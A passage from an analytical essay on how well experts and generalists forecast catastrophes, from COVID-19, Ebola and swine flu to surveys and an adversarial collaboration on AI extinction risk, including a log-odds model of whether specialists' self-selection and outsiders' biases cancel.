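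Superforecasters working for Good Judgment, a company that Tetlock co-founded, predicted how many COVID-19 cases the World Health Organization would have reported by 20 March 2020. On 20 February they put the chance of more than 200,000 cases at only 3 percent, according to Slate Star Codex's *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (2020). Two weeks later they saw no reason to change their minds, according to the Winton Centre's *New blog*. The count passed 200,000 on 19 March, and a public version of the question, Good Judgment Open's *How many total cases of Wuhan coronavirus (2019-nCoV) will have been reported* (2020), closed that day.

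They missed by only a day, and events with a 3 percent chance do sometimes happen, but their later forecasts are harder to excuse. Eurasia Group's *Superforecaster Fridays* (2020) shows that by 13 March they had raised their estimated chance of more than 200,000 cases to only 13 percent. The WHO had reported 125,288 cases the day before, about 7,000 more than the previous day. Epidemics tend to grow by a percentage, and growth at the same daily percentage would give about 198,000 cases by 20 March, compared with about 181,000 if 7,000 were added each day. The percentage had also been rising, so the chance of passing 200,000 was probably closer to even.

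Within days, however, superforecasters made a much better forecast for the following year. Krueger reports in *Getting It Righter* that on 17 March their forecasts implied a median of about 2.5 million deaths worldwide by the end of March 2021. The official count was 2.8 million. The example comes from the company, which had every reason to choose a good one, but it shows that superforecasters could foresee a disaster far larger than what they had seen so far.

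The closest thing to a direct comparison of specialists and generalists comes from early May. Recchia and colleagues report that McAndrew and Reich's specialists expected 256,000 US deaths by the end of the year, while users of the public forecasting site Metaculus expected 197,000. Both forecasts were too low, and the Metaculus forecast was further off. But Metaculus users appear to have forecast more accurately than specialists on several other questions about the pandemic.

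Slate Star Codex argues that the worst failure in early 2020 was a failure to act. Even a 10 percent chance of a devastating pandemic would have justified costly precautions, but many journalists and officials treated an unproven danger as if it did not exist. The journalist Kelsey Piper wrongly predicted in early February that the virus probably would not become a "nightmare pandemic", but she rightly advised people to prepare for one.

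### Ebola and the missing million cases

In September 2014, as Ebola spread quickly through West Africa, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published a projection by Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues. *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic* calculated that Liberia and Sierra Leone could have 550,000 cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after correcting for unreported cases. By the end of the epidemic, officials had recorded 28,610 cases and 11,308 deaths, mostly in those two countries and Guinea.

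The large number came from repeated doubling. Meltzer and colleagues expected about 8,000 reported cases by the end of September, with the total doubling roughly every 20 days. There are 112 days from then until 20 January, enough for 5.6 doublings, so

8,000 × 2^5.6 ≈ 390,000.

Cases in Liberia were doubling faster than that, which pushed the projection higher. The modellers who underestimated COVID-19 had expected growth to be slower than it was, but the danger here was that growth would slow before the end of the period. Meltzer and colleagues warned of this and suggested that three months might be a more suitable limit for such projections.

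They also made the projection on the condition that nobody stepped up the response or changed their behaviour. A forecast has to take account of how likely such a condition is. Imagine an official who thinks there is a 95 percent chance of a strong response, which would hold the epidemic to 20,000 cases, and a 5 percent chance of none, which would let it reach 550,000. Her expected number of cases is

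0.95 × 20,000 + 0.05 × 550,000 = 46,500.

She can publish the 550,000-case scenario while being almost sure it will not happen. It still matters to her decision because it accounts for more than half of the expected cases. If the strong response then happens and there are 20,000 cases, she has made no mistake.

The CDC was open that its higher estimates assumed no added response. Its *Questions and Answers* (2014) called the estimates "a warning and a call to action", and Meltzer and colleagues wrote that the higher figures would become very unlikely as help arrived. They also modelled a scenario in which the share of patients in treatment units or safe isolation rose to about 70 percent. In *Ebola in West Africa*, Frieden and Damon (2015) compare that scenario with what happened in Liberia. It projected 10,000 cases by late January, or 27,000 allowing for unreported cases, and the outcome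 was 8,500, or 24,000 with unreported cases. Frieden and Damon both worked for the CDC and were defending its record, but this is the fairer comparison because a response did take place.

The CDC's no-response scenario could still have been wrong. Chowell, Viboud and colleagues (2017), in *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa*, conclude that most models overestimated the epidemic, partly because they ignored that frightened people change their behaviour and that cases cluster within households. In the Guinean district where the epidemic probably began, growth was already slower than exponential before any large-scale response. The CDC's scenario was conditional on no change in behaviour, so such changes do not count against it, but the clustering does. Local records from before the response are a better test of the scenario than the final toll.

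Recchia and colleagues cite a review of published Ebola forecasts, which found that only 37 percent of the forecasts were within 50 percent of the true number of deaths. Four of the seven forecasts that the review treated as best-case scenarios were higher than the actual outcome. Specialists tended to overestimate the severity of Ebola but underestimate that of COVID-19.

### Two swine flu scares

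In early 1976, a new swine flu virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one. Officials feared a repeat of the 1918 influenza pandemic, and the US health secretary wrote of projections that the virus would kill a million Americans that year. In October the government began a campaign to vaccinate the whole population. The government stopped it in December, after more than 40 million vaccinations, because some recipients had developed Guillain–Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis. The feared epidemic never came, and the vaccine wasn't the reason, since the Fort Dix outbreak had died out months before anyone was vaccinated.

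Another swine flu virus did cause a pandemic in 2009, but it was much milder than officials had prepared for. That July, Britain's chief medical officer gave 65,000 British deaths as a worst case for planning, and the official toll was 457. Vaccination probably explains little of the difference, because it began only in October, when the autumn wave was already under way. One mild pandemic cannot show that planners set the worst case too high, because a worst case is supposed to be worse than what usually happens. To judge that, researchers would need to know how often outcomes come close to the worst cases planners announce.

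Officials can be blamed for doing too much or too little. Bausch and Edmunds (2018), in *Real-Time Modeling Should Be Routinely Integrated into Outbreak Response*, recall that critics accused the WHO of overreacting to the 2009 flu pandemic and then of reacting too slowly to Ebola.

### Warnings that people acted on

A low death toll after people take precautions is usually weak evidence that the danger was never serious, though some observers draw that conclusion. Suppose a health minister thinks a new virus is equally likely to be dangerous or harmless. A harmless virus will certainly cause few deaths, and a dangerous one has an 80 percent chance of causing few deaths if the country takes strong precautions. If the country takes them and few people die, the chance that the virus was dangerous falls only from 50 to 44 percent. Without precautions, a dangerous virus might have a 10 percent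 chance of causing few deaths, and the same low toll would then reduce the chance that it was dangerous to 9 percent.

Nigeria's Ebola outbreak shows how hard it is to judge a successful response. According to Frieden and Damon, a traveller from Liberia brought the virus there in July 2014. Health workers identified more than 800 contacts and made 19,000 home visits to check on them, and only 19 more people caught the disease. The outbreak might have died out with half the effort, or it might have overwhelmed Lagos. The epidemics in Liberia and Sierra Leone make the second possibility believable, but nobody can know which would have happened.

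People who issue warnings can also abuse this uncertainty by claiming credit whenever a disaster fails to happen. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci warned in 2014 that Ebola could soon have a million victims, and in February 2020 she urged people to prepare for the coronavirus. Slate Star Codex does not count the first warning as a failed prediction, because her point was that the epidemic might become that bad. This is a reasonable defence of her advice, but if warnings count as successes when disaster strikes and as precautions when it doesn't, no record could show that someone warns too often. To be judged, she would have to give a probability, preferably one for the outcome if people respond and another if they don't.

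Public warnings may not reflect what specialists believe. In Conversations with Tyler's *Philip E. Tetlock on Forecasting and Foraging as a Fox (Ep. 93)* (2020), Tetlock said that public health experts may think it much better to overestimate a virus than to underestimate it, because they are trying to influence behaviour. He did not regard that as forecasting. He added that epidemiologists had known about the danger from bat viruses similar to SARS many years before COVID-19. They were right about the kind of threat, but if they had announced a 30 to 50 percent chance of an outbreak every year, people would have stopped listening. Any assessment of such warnings should also count the years in which nothing happened.

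### Which disasters researchers study

Forecasts can look biased simply because researchers choose the outbreaks that turned out to be memorable. For example, 95 of 100 new outbreaks might kill 100 people each and the other five 100,000 each, with no way to tell in advance which will be which. A forecaster who knows these odds would correctly give every outbreak a median of 100 deaths and an average of about 5,100. If researchers study only the five large outbreaks, her median looks a thousand times too low and her average about twenty times too low. If they study only the small ones, her average looks about fifty times too high.

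COVID-19 was one of the large outbreaks, so the low forecasts of early 2020 do not show that people underestimate new diseases in general, just as the 1976 swine flu scare does not show that officials exaggerate them. Forecasts about one pandemic are also closely related, as the XPT's questions about language models were. The comparison between experts and laypeople in Britain is less vulnerable to this problem, because both groups were predicting the same events with the same deadline. But a group that gives lower numbers for everything will still look worse after a large disaster and better after a small one. Recording what different groups expect of every new outbreak, including those that stay small, would give a fairer picture.

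Even that record would provide little direct evidence about extinction. COVID-19 killed well under 1 percent of humanity, and the forecasters of 2020 could draw on earlier epidemics and daily counts of cases and deaths, which have no equivalent for extinction.

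## Do these biases cancel the self-selection of believers among experts?

Worried people may be more likely than others to become specialists in a danger, which would make specialists' estimates too high. Outsiders may dismiss what they cannot remember or fail to add up small yearly risks, which would make their estimates too low. The gap between the two groups' estimates reflects the combined size of these errors, not the size of each, so we can't conclude from it that the errors cancel and the truth lies about halfway between the groups.

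### One gap and two unknowns

The calculation is easiest in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. A 6 percent chance, for example, means odds of 0.06/0.94, or about 0.064. Multiplying the odds by a given factor always adds the same amount to the log-odds, so doubling a small risk adds about the same amount whether the risk started at 1 percent or at 1 in 10,000.

Let *T* be the true log-odds of human extinction by 2100, meaning those that an unbiased judge would give on today's evidence. Suppose that self-selection raises specialists' log-odds by *s* and that bias lowers outsiders' log-odds by *c*:

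specialists' log-odds = *T* + *s*

outsiders' log-odds = *T* − *c*

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves a gap of *s* + *c*. *T* drops out, so we cannot work out the true risk from the gap alone.

In the XPT, the specialists' median was 6 percent and the superforecasters' was 1 percent, so the specialists' odds were 6.3 times the superforecasters'. The correct estimate is 1 percent if self-selection explains the whole gap, and 6 percent if outsiders' bias does. If the two errors are equal, each changes the odds by a factor of 2.5, and the correct estimate is about 2.5 percent.

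The answer also depends on which outsiders we compare with the specialists. The public's median estimate was 5 percent when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the "1 in X" format.

| Outsiders' estimate | Specialists' odds divided by outsiders' | Truth if the gap is all selection | Truth if the errors are equal | Truth if the gap is all outsider bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
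| Superforecasters: 1% | 6.3 | 1% | 2.5% | 6% |
| Public: 5% | 1.2 | 5% | 5.5% | 6% |
| Public: 1 in 15 million | About 960,000 | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 15,000 | 6% |

The midpoint between the public's and the specialists' estimates is more than 800 times as high when the public's figure is 5 percent as when it is 1 in 15 million. The last row is also an unfair comparison, because the specialists answered in percentages. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting in a personal capacity under its announcement of the results, expected a change of wording to affect specialists less than the public, because most specialists already had considered views. Another commenter replied that the effect on specialists could still be a factor of thousands.

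The true risk may lie outside the range between the two groups' estimates, because both groups could be wrong in the same direction. If even the specialists' odds are three times too low, the risk is about 16 percent. If even the superforecasters' odds are three times too high, it is about 0.3 percent.

### What cancelling would require

Two errors can cancel only if they affect the same quantity, in opposite directions and by similar amounts. Self-selection affects experts' estimates of a catastrophe's probability, but many of the biases that writers cite against outsiders affect something else. Someone who would pay as much to save 2,000 birds as 200,000 is misjudging the value of a loss, and someone who evacuates slowly is failing to act. Neither error corrects a specialist's overestimate of the probability.

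Errors about different quantities can still offset each other in a decision. Suppose a government relies on specialists to estimate the probability of a catastrophe and on voters to set its priorities. If the specialists' estimate is ten times too high and the voters give the loss a tenth of the weight it deserves, the government will spend about the right amount, but only by luck. If the specialists then correct their mistake, it will spend too little.

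Some biases can raise probability estimates instead of lowering them. Vivid stories and the severity of an outcome can have this effect, and people who ignore the length of a period can overestimate the risk for the next few years. Nobody has measured the size of *s* or *c* for extinction, so there is no particular reason to expect them to be equal.

People also use "cancel" in two senses that lead to different answers. One is that the errors disappear when we average the groups. The average of the two log-odds is

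*T* + (*s* − *c*)/2,

which is correct only if *s* and *c* are equal. With the XPT's figures, that average is the 2.5 percent in the table. If the whole gap comes from one group's error, the average will be wrong by a factor of 2.5 in the odds.

The other sense is that both errors occur in the same specialist. Someone who chose to study pandemics because they frightened her has never lived through an extinction, and she may find it as hard to imagine as anyone else does. If specialists share outsiders' bias in full, their log-odds are *T* + *s* − *c*, while outsiders' are still *T* − *c*. The gap between them is *s*, so it can't be used to estimate *c*. If *s* and *c* are equal, the specialists' estimate of 6 percent is exactly right, even though self-selection explains the entire gap between them and the superforecasters. Averaging the two groups' estimates would then give a less accurate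 result than using the specialists' alone.

Self-selection could even favor people who are free of a bias. Suppose the true risk is 6 percent, nine people in ten have normalcy bias and estimate it at 1 percent, and the tenth lacks the bias and estimates it at 6 percent. If only people like the tenth study the danger, specialists' estimates will be unusual but correct. In the model, *s* would be zero, because it measures the error that self-selection adds to specialists' estimates, not how much specialists differ from everyone else.

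### What is known about the specialists

Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that about 42 percent of the specialists in the XPT said they had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. They also noted that 51 percent of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters.

Effective altruists have long treated extinction as one of the world's most important problems, so some specialists may have picked up high estimates of the risk from friends before studying the subject. But they may also have become concerned first and joined the movement afterward. A biologist who concludes from her own research that an engineered virus could kill everyone will find few other groups as eager to discuss it.

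The estimates for nuclear war do not fit the idea that specialists simply repeated the movement's views. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* is influential among effective altruists, guessed that nuclear war had a 0.1 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe between 2021 and 2120. Existential catastrophe includes more than extinction, yet the XPT's specialists gave a higher probability, 0.55 percent, for extinction alone by an earlier date.

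One reader thought that dropouts had also distorted the sample. Superforecasters enter tournaments regularly, but few specialists would spend a summer on one, so those who stayed may have been unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that humanity could soon die out. Participants who replied gave more ordinary reasons for losing enthusiasm. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and recalled often waiting more than a week for feedback. If people left because of the workload, the busiest specialists probably left first, and they may have been busy because they were worried. Everyone made private forecasts at the start, so researchers can check whether those who left were more or less alarmed than those who stayed.

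Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Studying AI teaches people little about nuclear weapons, so this pattern suggests that a general sense of how dangerous the world is affects all of a person's estimates. That sense could come from temperament, or from a reasoned view about something the dangers have in common, such as how well governments cope with emergencies or how easily a few thousand survivors could keep going.

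Even if temperament explains the correlation, the correlation cannot show whether the more worried or the calmer participants are mistaken. If each participant adds a personal amount to the log-odds of every danger, differences between these amounts will produce the correlation. Raising everybody's amount by 1 would raise all the estimates but leave the correlations unchanged, so they cannot show whether the average participant is too worried or too calm.

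Participants who best predicted other people's answers, those with high "intersubjective accuracy", gave lower estimates of every risk. Karger and colleagues add that people who were strongly convinced of the danger from AI overestimated how worried the other participants were. Such people may spend so much time with like-minded colleagues that they lose sight of what others believe. Peter McCluskey, the worried superforecaster whose account Astral Codex Ten quotes, admitted he had mostly forgotten that some smart people considered recent progress in AI to be hype. Yet he was right about that progress, which shows that someone can misjudge other people's opinions and still be right about the world.

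Karger and colleagues also found that these participants made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. They think this supports their idea that participants were looking for confirmation, a motive that would apply to sceptics too. A more charitable explanation is that someone who expects AI to become dangerous only when it is far more capable should make ordinary forecasts for the next two years and alarming ones for 2100.

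Specialists closer to the centre of the field give much higher numbers. In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk answered a survey before a summit on the subject. Their median chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent, with answers ranging from 5 to 95 percent. People who doubt the danger rarely become leaders in preventing it, so self-selection is probably stronger here than in the XPT. But these respondents have also spent years on the question. The survey also asked about a broader outcome than the XPT did, since humans could lose control of their future without dying out, and one respondent put extinction itself below 10 percent. The midpoint in the model therefore depends on whom we call a specialist. If we ignore the difference in outcomes and use 25 percent instead of the XPT specialists' 6,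 an even split with the superforecasters gives 5.5 percent instead of 2.5.

Self-selection may work in the opposite direction for other kinds of specialist. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares its Harvard audience with AI researchers surveyed in 2023, whose median estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5 percent. It mentions that career choice could lower the researchers' estimates, presumably because people who are very afraid of AI are reluctant to build it.

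The Harvard audience's median answer was already 40 to 60 percent before the talk. How much people had read or heard about the danger made no significant difference to their answers, so in this audience high estimates went with coming to the talk rather than with knowing more about the subject. After the talk, 60 percent of the 15 people who had known only a little about the arguments raised their estimates, and none lowered them. None of the ten who called themselves experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. The newcomers may have learned something important, or a persuasive speaker may have swayed them.

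Some specialists also entered the field without the belief in catastrophic risk that self-selection would predict. Yudkowsky recalls that he expected the greatest benefits from AI and at first felt "not the least anxiety" about it, and that he became worried only after working through the problems in detail. This is one man's recollection, but it illustrates how people can enter a field for its promise and discover the danger later.

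Generalists can be self-selected too. Astral Codex Ten reports that in the summer of 2022, Metaculus users gave a 30 percent chance of a global catastrophe by 2100, while the XPT's superforecasters gave 9 percent and its specialists 20 percent. Astral Codex Ten suggests that Metaculus may attract people who already worry about such risks. If so, replacing specialists with skilled generalists may not remove the selection effect.

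### Eight weeks of argument between sceptics and believers

To separate learning from self-selection, researchers could pick generalists at random, pay them to study a danger for a year, and see how their estimates changed. Nobody seems to have done this for extinction risks. The institute's later project on AI came closer than the XPT, because it gave sceptics much more time with the arguments, but the organisers chose participants for their opinions.

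For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had each given AI less than a 1 percent chance of causing extinction when they took part in the XPT. The 11 worried participants were specialists whom the organisers expected to give at least 10 percent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended some of them. Because the organisers deliberately chose people from both extremes, the gap between the groups is not a fair measure of *s* + *c* for specialists and outsiders in general.

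The project tests a popular explanation for the disagreement, that neither side has properly heard the other. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant spent 31. The sceptics read material recommended by Open Philanthropy's staff, and most of them attended question-and-answer sessions with people who work on AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with somebody from the other group and tried to summarise that person's views. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that both groups summarised each other's views well.

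They still hardly converged. The table gives their median estimates of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover) by 2100.

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% |
| Ratio of the groups' odds | 333 | 208 |
| Midpoint in log-odds | 1.8% | 1.7% |

Even this narrowing had little to do with persuasion. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

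Such stubbornness is common when opponents work together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports what scholars in various disputes said when asked whether they or their opponents had changed their minds. About 34 percent described some change, 24 percent described none, and 41 percent gave answers that amounted to "it's complicated". The failure to agree about AI is therefore only weak evidence that either side was unusually closed-minded.

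Sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a rapid extinction unlikely. Worried participants pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to others, as it was to large mammals on most continents after humans came. A believer might call the sceptics' assumption normalcy bias, and a sceptic might say that the believers are treating a vivid story as evidence. Neither criticism shows which side is right, because the assumption of slow change works well in most periods but fails badly in a few, and the strength of the comparison with mammals depends on how closely AI resembles a species.

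Both groups also relied on their peers. One of the most informative things participants could learn by 2030 was whether others in their own group had changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because participants would infer that people they trusted had learned something important, not because they wanted to conform. That is sensible, but if each of 11 specialists believes in a danger partly because the other ten do, their agreement is much weaker evidence than 11 separate judgements. The same applies to superforecasters who reassure one another.

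The organisers noticed that sceptics met deadlines more reliably and were more communicative by email. Some early readers of the report guessed that the worried participants were more open to new experiences. Personality could well influence who becomes a superforecaster and who becomes a specialist in AI risk, but it is harder to see how being prompt and communicative would make someone right about AI.

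### Explaining the other side away

Almost every psychological explanation of why outsiders are too calm has a counterpart that explains why specialists are too worried.

| Tendency | Why estimates might be too low | Why estimates might be too high |
|---|---|---|
| Judging by what comes to mind | Nobody remembers an extinction | Specialists imagine one every working day |
| Following other people | Calm neighbours are reassuring | Worried colleagues are alarming |
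| Misjudging combinations of events | People forget that any one of several dangers could strike | People find a long, detailed story too convincing |
| Believing what suits us | It is comfortable to think that life will go on | A grave danger makes a specialist's work more important |

A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued that the last row is lopsided. If people who work on AI safety are right, they may be among the most important people in history, which gives them a strong motive to believe they are right, while superforecasters would lose little by raising their estimates from 1 in 1,000 to 2 or 3 percent. This is a reasonable point about careers and status, but it leaves out how unpleasant the belief is. Someone who accepts a 20 percent chance that everyone will die this century has to live with that thought, and perhaps change jobs because of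 it. We would need to know how strongly each motive affects people's estimates, and no one has measured that.

These explanations are also weaker than they seem, even when they are true. Suppose someone thinks a technology is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and believes that specialists would be worried in 90 percent of cases if it were dangerous and in 30 percent if it were safe. On learning that they are worried, she should raise the chance of danger to 75 percent. If she then realises that only worried people enter the field, so that specialists would be worried 90 percent of the time either way, their worry is no longer evidence and she should return to 50 percent, but no lower. Showing that specialists would believe in a danger whether or not it existed is therefore not evidence that the danger doesn't exist.

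Likewise, if outsiders would be calm whether or not the world was dangerous, their calm is not evidence of either safety or danger. Someone who fully accepts both explanations, self-selection among experts and bias among outsiders, can learn nothing from either group's opinion and has to examine the arguments about bombs, viruses and machines directly.

After the XPT, Scott Alexander tried in Astral Codex Ten to judge the forecasters by their arguments. He had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33 percent, far above either group's estimate, and looked for reasons to discount the result. He decided that neither bad incentives nor incompetence could explain the low estimates, since participants earned most of their rewards for other things and did well on questions with good historical data. But he found some of the superforecasters' reported arguments poor, such as the suggestion that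 AI could not understand causality. He lowered his own estimate only to between 20 and 25 percent. Judging people by their arguments is fairer than judging them by their psychology, but people easily find an argument poor when they dislike its conclusion.

Yudkowsky warns about this in the same chapter that lists reasons why people may underestimate global risks. He describes a study in which students read arguments for and against gun control and affirmative action. The students spent more effort attacking the arguments they disagreed with, and reading an apparently balanced set made their opinions more extreme. Those who knew most about politics were the most prone to these faults, because they knew more facts they could use in counterarguments. Yudkowsky tells readers that if he has merely taught them another bias to accuse people of, "I have actually harmed you". Specialists and superforecasters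 also know plenty of facts they could use this way, so neither group can assume that its skill in argument protects it from these faults.

His remedy is to check one's own ideas for errors as carefully as other people's, and outsiders can partly check whether someone does. Rosenberg and colleagues found that worried participants were more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, while sceptics doubted that such arguments help to predict the future. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary said this difference means little until we know whether worried participants trust such arguments in general or only about AI. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory, because there is no precedent to cite. Researchers could test both groups on unrelated disputes, using long theoretical arguments that lead to comforting conclusions.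 A believer who rejected such an argument, or a sceptic who accepted it, would be applying a different standard to AI.
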